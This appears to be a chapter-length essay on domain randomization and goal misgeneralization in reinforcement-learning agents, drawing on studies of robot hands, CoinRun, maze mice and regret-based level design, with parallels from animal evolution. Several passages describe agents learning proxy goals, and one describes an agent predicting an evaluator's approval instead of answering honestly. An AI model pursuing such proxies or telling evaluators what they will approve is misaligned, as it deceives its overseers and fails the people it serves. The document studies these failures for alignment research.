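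Sometimes no fixed behaviour is an acceptable compromise across all the randomized systems. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems where no single static linear controller, which reacts only to the present state, can stabilize every system, but a controller that also uses recent history can.

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on the real arm.

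| Policy | Success on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, no randomization | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomized | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized | 70% | 20 |
| Recurrent memory, randomized | 89% | 28 |

Randomization made a larger difference than memory. The advantage of memory is less certain, because the 67% success rate comes from 12 trials and has a standard error of 14 points. When the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

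The choice of which properties to vary mattered a great deal. Without simulated sensor noise, the recurrent policy's success fell from 89% to 25%, although most of the other properties still varied. With a fixed delay between actions it fell to 29%, and with fixed puck friction to 48%. A policy can estimate the friction, but it has to tolerate random sensor errors because it cannot predict them. One policy can therefore adapt to some properties and hedge against others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that varying the table height and camera position helped robots more than varying backgrounds, lighting and clutter, though varying everything worked best.

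Results from walking robots are mixed. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), recurrent policies trained with randomization performed best. Without randomization, recurrent policies earned more reward in training than memoryless ones but transferred no better, probably because they had fitted the simulator too closely. In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), a memoryless policy did best in every test on the real humanoid, but the researchers didn't try their recurrent policy there because it might have run too slowly. Memory makes adaptation possible, but a memoryless policy may be good enough if the current observation contains most of the information the robot needs.

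### The Rubik's cube hand

The best-known test of adaptation under randomization is OpenAI's robot hand, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI trained the hand's control network entirely in simulation. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, and the network learned to carry out each turn or flip without dropping the cube.

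The team replaced the fixed distribution of settings with one that widened automatically. Training began in a single simulated world matched to the real hand. The algorithm then repeatedly set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and measured the policy's performance. The range widened if average performance was above an upper threshold and narrowed if it was below a lower one.

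On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of orientations, a policy trained this way averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time on ranges set by hand. Transfer kept improving as the ranges widened, so the amount of variation did matter here. But the later policies had also trained for longer, so the separate effect of variation is hard to measure beyond the equal-time comparison. With the real cube, the best policy completed a full scramble of 43 turns and flips in two of ten trials.

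Akkaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy was adapting within an episode. In 10,000 simulated trials, the hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip and eventually settled at about 4 seconds per flip. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the researchers disturbed it in one of three ways.

- They erased the network's memory but left the physics unchanged. The next flip took longer, and the hand then sped up again.
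- They left the memory alone but redrew the physical settings. The hand slowed down and also failed more often than after a memory reset, probably because it was still acting on its estimate of the old physics.
- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

The memory reset is the most informative test, because it changed nothing except the network's memory. But that memory might have held only the cube's latest movements, so the team also trained classifiers to read physical properties from it. At the start of an episode, the classifiers were close to chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but their accuracy soon rose above 80%. For the block task, accuracy after 4.8 seconds was 68% for the policy with the narrowest training ranges and 83%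 for the one with the widest. This is good evidence that the policy estimated the physics of its environment and that broader training made it do so more.

The broken-joint result resembles development in some organisms, where early experience sets a trait that later experience only partly revises. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have locked in some information, or that it may have had less time to learn about the fault.

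### Recognizing a world or learning a new one

Discovering how an unfamiliar world works takes a more general ability than estimating a single number such as friction or size. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes an agent called AdA, trained in simulated 3D worlds that each had their own rules about objects. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched and a new one appear in their place. AdA often couldn't see these rules. It had up to six trials at each training task. The world reset between trials, but AdA kept its memory.

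On tasks it had never seen, AdA tried combinations of objects, found one that worked, and then repeated it more efficiently. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of test tasks, and on 30 tasks designed by hand it improved about as fast as human players did. It did better with a longer memory, and when its training pool had 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. Agents trained mostly on tasks at the edge of their ability did far better than agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool. AdA failed a task that humans could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such tasks very rarely came up in training.

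AdA might have succeeded by matching each new world to a similar one from training or by working out its rules afresh. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates these two possibilities for world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe after each action. In environment recognition, the network has stored a model of each training environment and uses the context to pick the right one. In environment learning, it builds its predictions from the context itself. This distinction closely resembles the one between memorizing and generalizing predictors in the urn experiments.

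If $T$ is the length of the context and $N$ the number of training environments, their upper limits on the error in a new environment have roughly the form

$$\text{recognition: } \frac{k(N-1)}{\sqrt{T}} + \Delta, \qquad \text{learning: } \frac{K}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the mismatch between the new environment and the closest stored one, and $K$ increases with the complexity of the environment. More context never removes $\Delta$, but it can reduce the error of environment learning towards zero. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove which method a network will adopt, so Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated mazes. Each training set had 320 million images, taken from either 128 or 32,000 mazes in walks of either 100 or 10,000 steps. The table shows how closely the predicted next image matched the real one after 10,000 steps of context, in decibels (higher is better).

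| Training data | Familiar mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, short walks | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| 128 mazes, long walks | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 mazes, short walks | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| 32,000 mazes, long walks | 25.1 | 24.7 |

The network predicted well in new mazes only when it was trained on many mazes with long walks. With few mazes and long walks, it did best of all on familiar mazes but much worse on new ones, as would be expected if it were recognizing mazes it had seen before. The total amount of data was the same in every condition.

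In a second task, the networks predicted the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, in environments with different gravity, masses and pole lengths. Training on 16 environments from a wide range worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and both worked far worse than training on 8,000 from the wide range. As with the tasks in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, the number of environments was a poor measure of how varied they were.

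### Language-model agents in unfamiliar domains

Developers now also randomize the environments of language-model agents, which act by writing commands. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) replaces sensor noise with noisy text, mechanical faults with temporary errors from online services, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which training environments best preserve an agent's ability in other domains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of four domains at a time (online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, household chores and a science laboratory) and tested it on the rest. Training usually made the model worse in the other domains. The loss was smallest after training on the laboratory or Sokoban, where the model had to read long descriptions and plan many steps. It was largest after training on household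 chores, even though they are more realistic than Sokoban. The correlation between these features and smaller losses is weak evidence because it rests on only four domains.

Their intervention is more convincing. They added text about irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes and left the goals and rewards unchanged. When the model had first practised on examples from several domains, its success elsewhere was 6 to 33% higher, in relative terms, than after the same training without the added text. Success there was still slightly or clearly lower than before training, so the added text limited the damage but did not create a general skill. The agent probably learns to pick out what matters, as with Tobin and colleagues' random textures.

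Letting the model reason in writing before each action had a larger effect in some cases. After training on household chores, this version succeeded at 30.5% of shopping tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. Another version did slightly better at the chores themselves without written reasoning. A fixed habit can therefore look as good as a flexible method until the model is tested in a new domain.

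### Varying the means and varying the objective

Almost all the variation in these experiments affects how to succeed rather than what counts as success. Akkaya and colleagues always rewarded the hand for bringing the cube closer to the next required position and penalized it for dropping the cube. They state explicitly that the policy's learning within an episode was about the physics. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face, it usually turned that face back and resumed the original move. Wang and colleagues' world models had no reward.

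In such cases, biology predicts that behaviour will vary while the objective stays the same, just as the flea's helmet varies but always serves survival. The gripper with memory squeezes some objects gently and others hard, in each case to lift the object with as little force as possible. The other gripper's fixed squeeze serves the same aim, so it isn't evidence of a more stable goal.

The trainer has to randomize the reward to make the objective itself conditional. Goal-conditioned training does this by drawing a goal $g$ for each episode, giving it to the agent as an input, and replacing $r(s,a)$ with $r(s,a,g)$. Peng and colleagues did this with the puck's target, and AdA also received an encoded goal for each task. Both agents had to discover the physics or the rules, but not the goal. We can still describe such an agent as having the constant objective "achieve whatever the input specifies",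 whereas "move the puck to the left corner" describes its objective in only some episodes.

The cue can be something other than an instruction, such as the child in the room for the tidying robot that left toys out. An agent that can observe its rewards may not need a separate cue. If the trainer rewards the gripper for lifting objects in some episodes and for leaving them in place in others, the gripper could try lifting once and infer from the reward which rule applies, just as it infers friction. Chen and colleagues note that their results extend easily to rewards that depend on hidden settings.

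Domain randomization can also leave a mistaken objective in place. If an agent is rewarded as much for clearing every surface as for tidying up, varying the lighting, floors and dishes across thousands of simulated homes would not correct the reward.

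## When does varied training teach the intended goal instead of a proxy?

Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents with a simple video game, and later work measured how often training has to include a case where the proxy goal fails.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they haven't trained on. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply is practically unlimited, and the levels vary widely in difficulty. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

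In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept running right in all 114 cases. "Move right" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "get the coin" or "reach the wall".

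In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin ran into it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Running to the right end collected the coin in every level, so the variety of the levels didn't help teach the intended goal. It did teach the agent to handle unfamiliar obstacles. Langosco and colleagues list such robust abilities as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that had memorized a few levels would get stuck in a new one.

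They then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made agents go for the coin much more often in tests, and larger shares helped more. They write that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

The new coin positions don't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere. Limited variation worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner first wastes little time if the cheese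 is nearby.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise account of which variation matters. A level in their sense is any single training situation, such as one maze or one home. Let $V_R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V_{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the same for the proxy goal $\tilde R$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

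$$\arg\max_\pi V_{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V_R(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy scores more than $C$ below the maximum under the intended goal. For the surface-clearing robot, a home with only clutter on its tables is non-distinguishing, and the clock repairer's home is distinguishing. The definitions treat the two goals differently because the question is whether training ever penalizes the proxy.

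Trouble arises when distinguishing levels make up a small share $p$ of training but a large share $q$ of the situations the agent meets in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Real training never reaches the exact maximum, so they assume only that it ends within some margin $\varepsilon$ of it. If $p \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in use and satisfies both

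$$V_R(\pi;\text{training}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\text{training}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V_R(\pi;\text{use}) < \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\text{use}) - qC.$$

So a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $p$.

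For example, suppose the maximum reward is 1, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses all of it in the 1% of training levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. The average loss is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, so training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may never remove the proxy. If the two goals conflict in 90% of the situations the policy meets in use, it loses 0.9 on average.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, because it makes no assumption about which policies a network tends to learn. A share above $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee the intended goal either. With $p = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent could still pursue the proxy in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, since $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$.

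### How many such levels does training need?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the necessary share in three simulated mazes, each a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. A mouse always earned its reward for the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
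| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

The last column gives the share at which domain randomization stopped producing goal misgeneralization. At smaller shares, the mouse did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so it had not failed to learn.

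A small share of the training levels can still be a large number. In the corner maze, training lasted 200 million steps and brought 256 new levels every 32,768 steps, for a total of about 1.5 million. At a share of 1%, the mouse therefore trained on roughly 15,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner, and it still learned to go to the corner. Each batch of 256 contained only two or three of these levels, so the others could outweigh their effect on the weights.

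This supports the earlier prediction that conditions that are rare in training only weakly shape behaviour. It also means that broader training can make an agent more likely to learn a proxy. Suppose 100 of a robot's 1,000 training homes are distinguishing. If the developer adds 9,000 varied homes that aren't, the share falls from 10% to 1%, which would have been too low in two of the three mazes.

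Training for longer helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. The extra steps helped less as that share shrank, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what better methods of choosing levels mostly achieved in 200 million.

The threshold also depends on how easily the network can learn the proxy. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiment, six grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When a single grid marked the dish, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels, but adding more dish grids made it much less robust. A share of distinguishing levels that was enough in one task, such as the 2% in CoinRun, may therefore be far too low in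 another.

### Which goal wins when nothing separates them?

If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, which one the agent learns depends on the network's own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

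Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

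Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

After its scores were fitted to some of the pairs, this model correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. The agents usually followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, so the result may depend on the particular shapes and colours. Developers can't safely assume that networks always prefer one kind of feature.

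The kind of variation also mattered. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than when it appeared only in the second object. They valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would value red more and diamonds less than an agent trained on a blue cross and then a red diamond. This fits the idea that what stays constant in training shapes the goal.

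The order of the two stages could also change the agent's final preferences considerably when the objects shared a feature. This makes the experiment hard to compare with the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the agent trained on a random mixture of levels throughout. Brown and Young varied the goals' features and their order, but not the share of distinguishing levels.

### Judging an agent by its worst level

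If averaging dilutes rare failures, one solution is to stop judging policies by their average performance. For example, two mice might be trained in a corner maze where 1% of levels are distinguishing. One always takes the shortest path to the corner. The other always looks for the cheese but is slightly slow, so it loses 0.02 in every level.

| Mouse | Average loss in training | Loss in its worst level |
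|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner, efficiently | 0.01 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, slightly slowly | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training on average reward favours the first mouse, but anyone who compared their worst levels would choose the second.

The loss in this table is called regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\theta) - V_R(\pi;\theta).$$

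Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for *minimax expected regret*. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this worst case:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Their second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum satisfies

$$V_R(\pi;\text{use}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\text{use}) - \varepsilon,$$

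whatever mixture of levels it meets in use, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy could then be best in every level and have no regret anywhere, so the minimum is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has at most $\varepsilon$ regret even on the worst mixture, and so on any other. The share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution doesn't appear in the result.

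The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. The gripper that couldn't observe friction had no perfect policy, because any first squeeze was wrong for one kind of object. If a lot of regret is unavoidable in the worst mixture of levels, the agent has no incentive to reduce its regret below that amount in an easier mixture, even if it could.

Training on the levels where the agent earned the least reward failed badly in the two mazes where Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it. In the corner maze, usually about 80% of the levels that the adversary kept had walls cutting the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No policy can earn any reward when the cheese is unreachable, and agents trained this way didn't even learn to handle ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero wherever success is impossible.

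### How regret-based environment design finds rare levels

The practical methods belong to a field called unsupervised environment design, in which a second program chooses training levels while the agent learns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomization is the special case where that program assigns every level the same value and so picks at random.

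Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that choose levels by regret. The first, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on these. If the agent always runs to the corner, the few levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so they stay in the collection and the agent meets them much more often. The developer doesn't need to know the proxy goal. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it has just used, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

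In the corner maze, when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, both methods prevented goal misgeneralization and domain randomization did not. When ACCEL had the exact regret, which the researchers computed with a path-finding algorithm, it was very robust in all three mazes at every share above zero that they tried, down to one level in 100,000. When the share was zero, ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to make more common, but it still succeeded when the researchers also allowed edits that could move the cheese. Both methods took almost twice as long to run as domain randomization, and some agents still failed to reach the cheese in certain places.

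Outside small mazes, exact regret usually can't be computed, because that requires the optimal policy. The experiments therefore also used an estimate, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average there. In the corner maze, one lucky visit to the cheese shows that the level is solvable, but in Keys and Chests the estimate failed. Suppose a level has three chests, but the mouse spends so long gathering keys that it only ever opens one. Its best and current returns are both 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although a better policy would earn up to 2 more. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization, apparently because it was more effective at filling its collection with the wrong levels.

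*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and introduces a measure that outperformed them, especially in larger environments. The paper presents this measure as a way to improve performance in new levels, not to prevent goal misgeneralization, but it addresses the weakness that Keys and Chests exposed. *Dreaming in Code* instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. This could be a poor way to correct a proxy goal, since an agent that always runs to the corner may never solve the levels it most needs to train on.

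### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is trivially true in the mazes, because the program gives a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. It is less likely to be true for the tidying robot. If the trainer scores photographs by how empty the tables look, the robot gets full marks for boxing up the half-assembled clock, so training in the clock repairer's home provides no evidence against clearing every surface.

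Regret-based design could make such an error worse. A robot that sensibly leaves the clock alone would score below the maximum in that home, so its measured regret would be high, and the adversary would keep selecting that home until the robot learned to clear the bench. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in those cases.

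For some pairs of goals, an agent may learn the proxy even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator approves. The agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. These two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, and in those cases the dishonest answer earns the reward. Adding more cases doesn't help unless the trainer has another way to check the answers.

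### Rare environments in nature

Biologists have studied the same dilution in organisms that seldom meet some of the conditions they could face. Suppose a harmful mutation lowers fitness by $s$, but only in an environment that a fraction $\phi$ of individuals encounter. On average, carriers are worse off by only $\phi s$. In the simplest model, each individual has one copy of the gene, a fraction $u$ of working copies mutate each generation, and none mutate back. The broken version then settles at a frequency of

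$$\frac{u}{\phi s}$$

as long as this is below 1. With $u = 0.00001$ and $s = 0.01$, the frequency is 0.1% if everyone meets the environment and 10% if one individual in a hundred does. If only one in a thousand does, the working version disappears.

The parallel with the first theorem is close. Selection and training on average reward both weight each environment by its frequency, and below some threshold a rare environment has little effect on either. An organism loses the trait when $\phi s$ falls to the mutation rate $u$, and an agent may keep the proxy when its average loss is no greater than the margin $\varepsilon$.

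Some genetic evidence fits this account. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* found that genes inactive throughout the life cycle studied, which presumably work under other conditions, varied more between individuals. Weak selection would produce this pattern. *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection* found that yeast populations kept more genetic diversity when nutrients fluctuated than when they stayed constant, which also suggests less efficient selection. The review *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion* (2020) describes a similar disadvantage for generalists. Selection on them is weaker in any one environment because they use several, so they may adapt to each more slowly than specialists do.

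The parallel fails in two ways. First, mutations keep damaging an organism's genes, so a trait for rare conditions decays unless selection maintains it, whereas a network's weights change only through training. Second, once an agent has mastered the common levels, most of the reward it can still gain is in the rare ones, which may be why longer training helped in Cheese on a Dish.

The other difference is how failure affects future exposure. *Mutational collapse of fitness in marginal habitats* (Kawecki, Barton and Fry, 1997) models a population that lives mainly in one habitat and partly in another that contributes little to its reproduction. If that contribution is below a threshold, selection can't keep out mutations that do harm only there. As fitness in the marginal habitat falls, the habitat contributes even less, selection there weakens further, and the population ends up specialized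 on its main habitat. Regret-based design does the opposite: the worse the agent does in a level, the more often it has to practise there. Natural selection has no such mechanism, but a trainer who sees the robot ruin a clock can add more homes with half-finished work on the tables.

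## Does varied selection make agents pursue the thing selected for?

When training tasks differ enough, they may have nothing in common except that the agent gets a score. The theory predicts that objectives that stay constant across training become fixed, so broad training might produce an agent whose goal is the score itself. The tidying robot would then care how the trainer rates its photographs, and would care about the rooms only as a means to good ratings. Animals offer a long-running comparison, since their ancestors lived in many different environments that all selected for leaving descendants.

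### Inherited rewards and learned preferences

As far as anyone can tell, other animals don't pursue descendants as such. They inherit a limited set of things they find pleasant or unpleasant, then learn which objects, places and actions lead to them. They can also inherit something more flexible than a list of likes and dislikes.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, they would receive an infusion into the mouth of a solution three times as salty as seawater. The solution disgusted the rats, and they learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these animals had never experienced.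 The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the attraction partly reversed.

The rats can't have learned this attraction from past rewards, because salt at that strength had only ever disgusted them. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a signal is by combining what the animal has learned (this lever means salt) with its current bodily state. The rat's desire for salt therefore has a reaction norm, with sodium deficiency as the cue. Laboratory rats rarely need this response, but wild animals often run short of sodium, so selection had plenty of opportunity to shape it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found the same reversal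 in dopamine neurons, whose activity fell below its usual level when rats tasted salt normally and peaked when they tasted it after sodium depletion. The paper says that salt is apparently the only food that can either punish or reward depending on the body's needs, so most desires are probably less flexible.

Chicks inherit a rough description of what to look for and learn the rest. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns and objects that start moving by themselves, according to the review by Versace and Vallortigara. They then imprint on the first conspicuous object they meet, which means they become attached to it and follow it. In nature that object is usually the mother hen, but in a laboratory it can be something artificial. A chick that follows an artificial object is pursuing a proxy that worked well in nearly every environment its ancestors met.

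Inherited preferences can also change quickly. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* (Günther, Knight and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on fruit flies descended from a single wild female. The flies preferred one yeast strain to another when both were grown in strawberry juice. In three populations, the researchers bred only from females that chose the less popular strain. After ten generations, or about six months, these populations were attracted to it, while unselected populations hadn't changed. The change could be genetic or epigenetic, or it could come from the flies' microbes. The original flies' preference also depended on the juice, since they were attracted to the less popular strain when it was grown in plum or apple juice.

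The egg-laying experiments described earlier changed how well flies learned, whereas this one changed what attracted them. In both, the experimenters made up a rule, and only the flies that met it bred. The simplest reading of this experiment is that the flies evolved an attraction to a smell, since they could not have learned of the rule from anything they sensed.

### When drives are not enough

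In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny asked when evolution should produce anything more elaborate than a drive, an internal signal such as thirst that pushes an animal to correct an imbalance. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny treats beliefs and preferences differently, and he uses hostile environments to explain beliefs. A cockroach can rely on a single cue, a puff of air, as its signal to run. But single cues are easy to fake. For example, some predators lure fireflies by copying the flashes of potential mates. When other organisms mislead an animal, it does better if it combines several cues and has more than one possible response, and Sterelny sees this as the origin of belief-like states.

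The same argument doesn't work for preferences, because the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other. Thirst is usually a reliable sign that the body needs water, so Sterelny thinks drives with a fixed order of priority can handle most needs. Preferences, which represent an outcome in the world, become worthwhile when an animal can choose among many actions, or when its needs change or are new to its species. *Drives and Preferences* (2005) summarizes his example of social status. The situations that raise an ape's rank have no sight or feeling in common, so an ape has to represent social relationships to seek rank.

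Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that the line between drives and preferences is so sharp. The male sex drive has a target in the outside world, and simple associative learning can give an animal new wants, such as a liking for a landmark it passes on the way to food. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, gives a broader reason for preferences to evolve. Actions bring different gains and losses in water, energy, risk and mating opportunities, and an animal needs a common scale to compare them.

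On any of these accounts, a complex environment favours more flexible motivation, and an animal may come to want something as abstract as rank. An ape can observe effects of rank within days, but the number of its grandchildren becomes clear only after it has made nearly all its choices, so a preference for grandchildren would give it little guidance.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose a designer wants an agent to achieve high fitness $F$ across a distribution of environments, and can choose the reward $r$ that the agent learns from. The best reward function is

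$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_E\big[F(h(A, r, E))\big],$$

where $h(A, r, E)$ is the life history of agent $A$ as it learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$. The obvious choice is to reward the agent for fitness itself, but this turned out not to be the best.

In their first experiment, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between environments but stayed the same within a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one led to the highest fitness:

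| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty of this kind. But if the penalty was too large, the agent drank plenty and ate too little.

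In the second experiment, food was hidden in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat the food at once, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appeared, the agent was ready to eat it, whereas an agent rewarded only for fitness still had to learn how. Someone who watched the first half would have correctly concluded that the agent's goal was to open boxes.

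The results fit the theory about what should be inherited and what should be learned. Water was equally useful in every environment, so its value became part of the reward function, but its location varied, so each agent had to learn where it was.

Fitness makes a poor reward here because the agent's learning is limited. With unlimited experience, the agent would learn the best behaviour for whatever reward it had, so a reward for fitness would work about as well as any other. In a short life, the agent learns better from a reward that comes earlier or more often. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* also found alternative rewards that outperformed the natural one, and lists short lifetimes, distributions of environments and changing environments as the cases where searching for them might help most. Varied selection can therefore make the best reward less like the selection criterion.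 But Singh and colleagues found the best rewards by trying every candidate on a list, so their results don't show whether evolution would find them.

### Is reproduction what humans were selected for?

Humans are the most disputed case because they can understand reproductive success and plan for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, is among those who see human behaviour as a warning. On this view, evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they passed on by having children or helping relatives. They evolved desires that served this end, such as the desire for sex. Their descendants then invented contraception, which let them satisfy that desire without having children.

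A man who understands evolution perfectly well could have hundreds of children through sperm banks with little effort or expense, yet hardly any men want to. So ignorance doesn't explain why people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. If so much selection for reproduction produced intelligent beings who know what they were selected for and don't care about it, training an AI on exactly the right reward might not make it care about that reward either.

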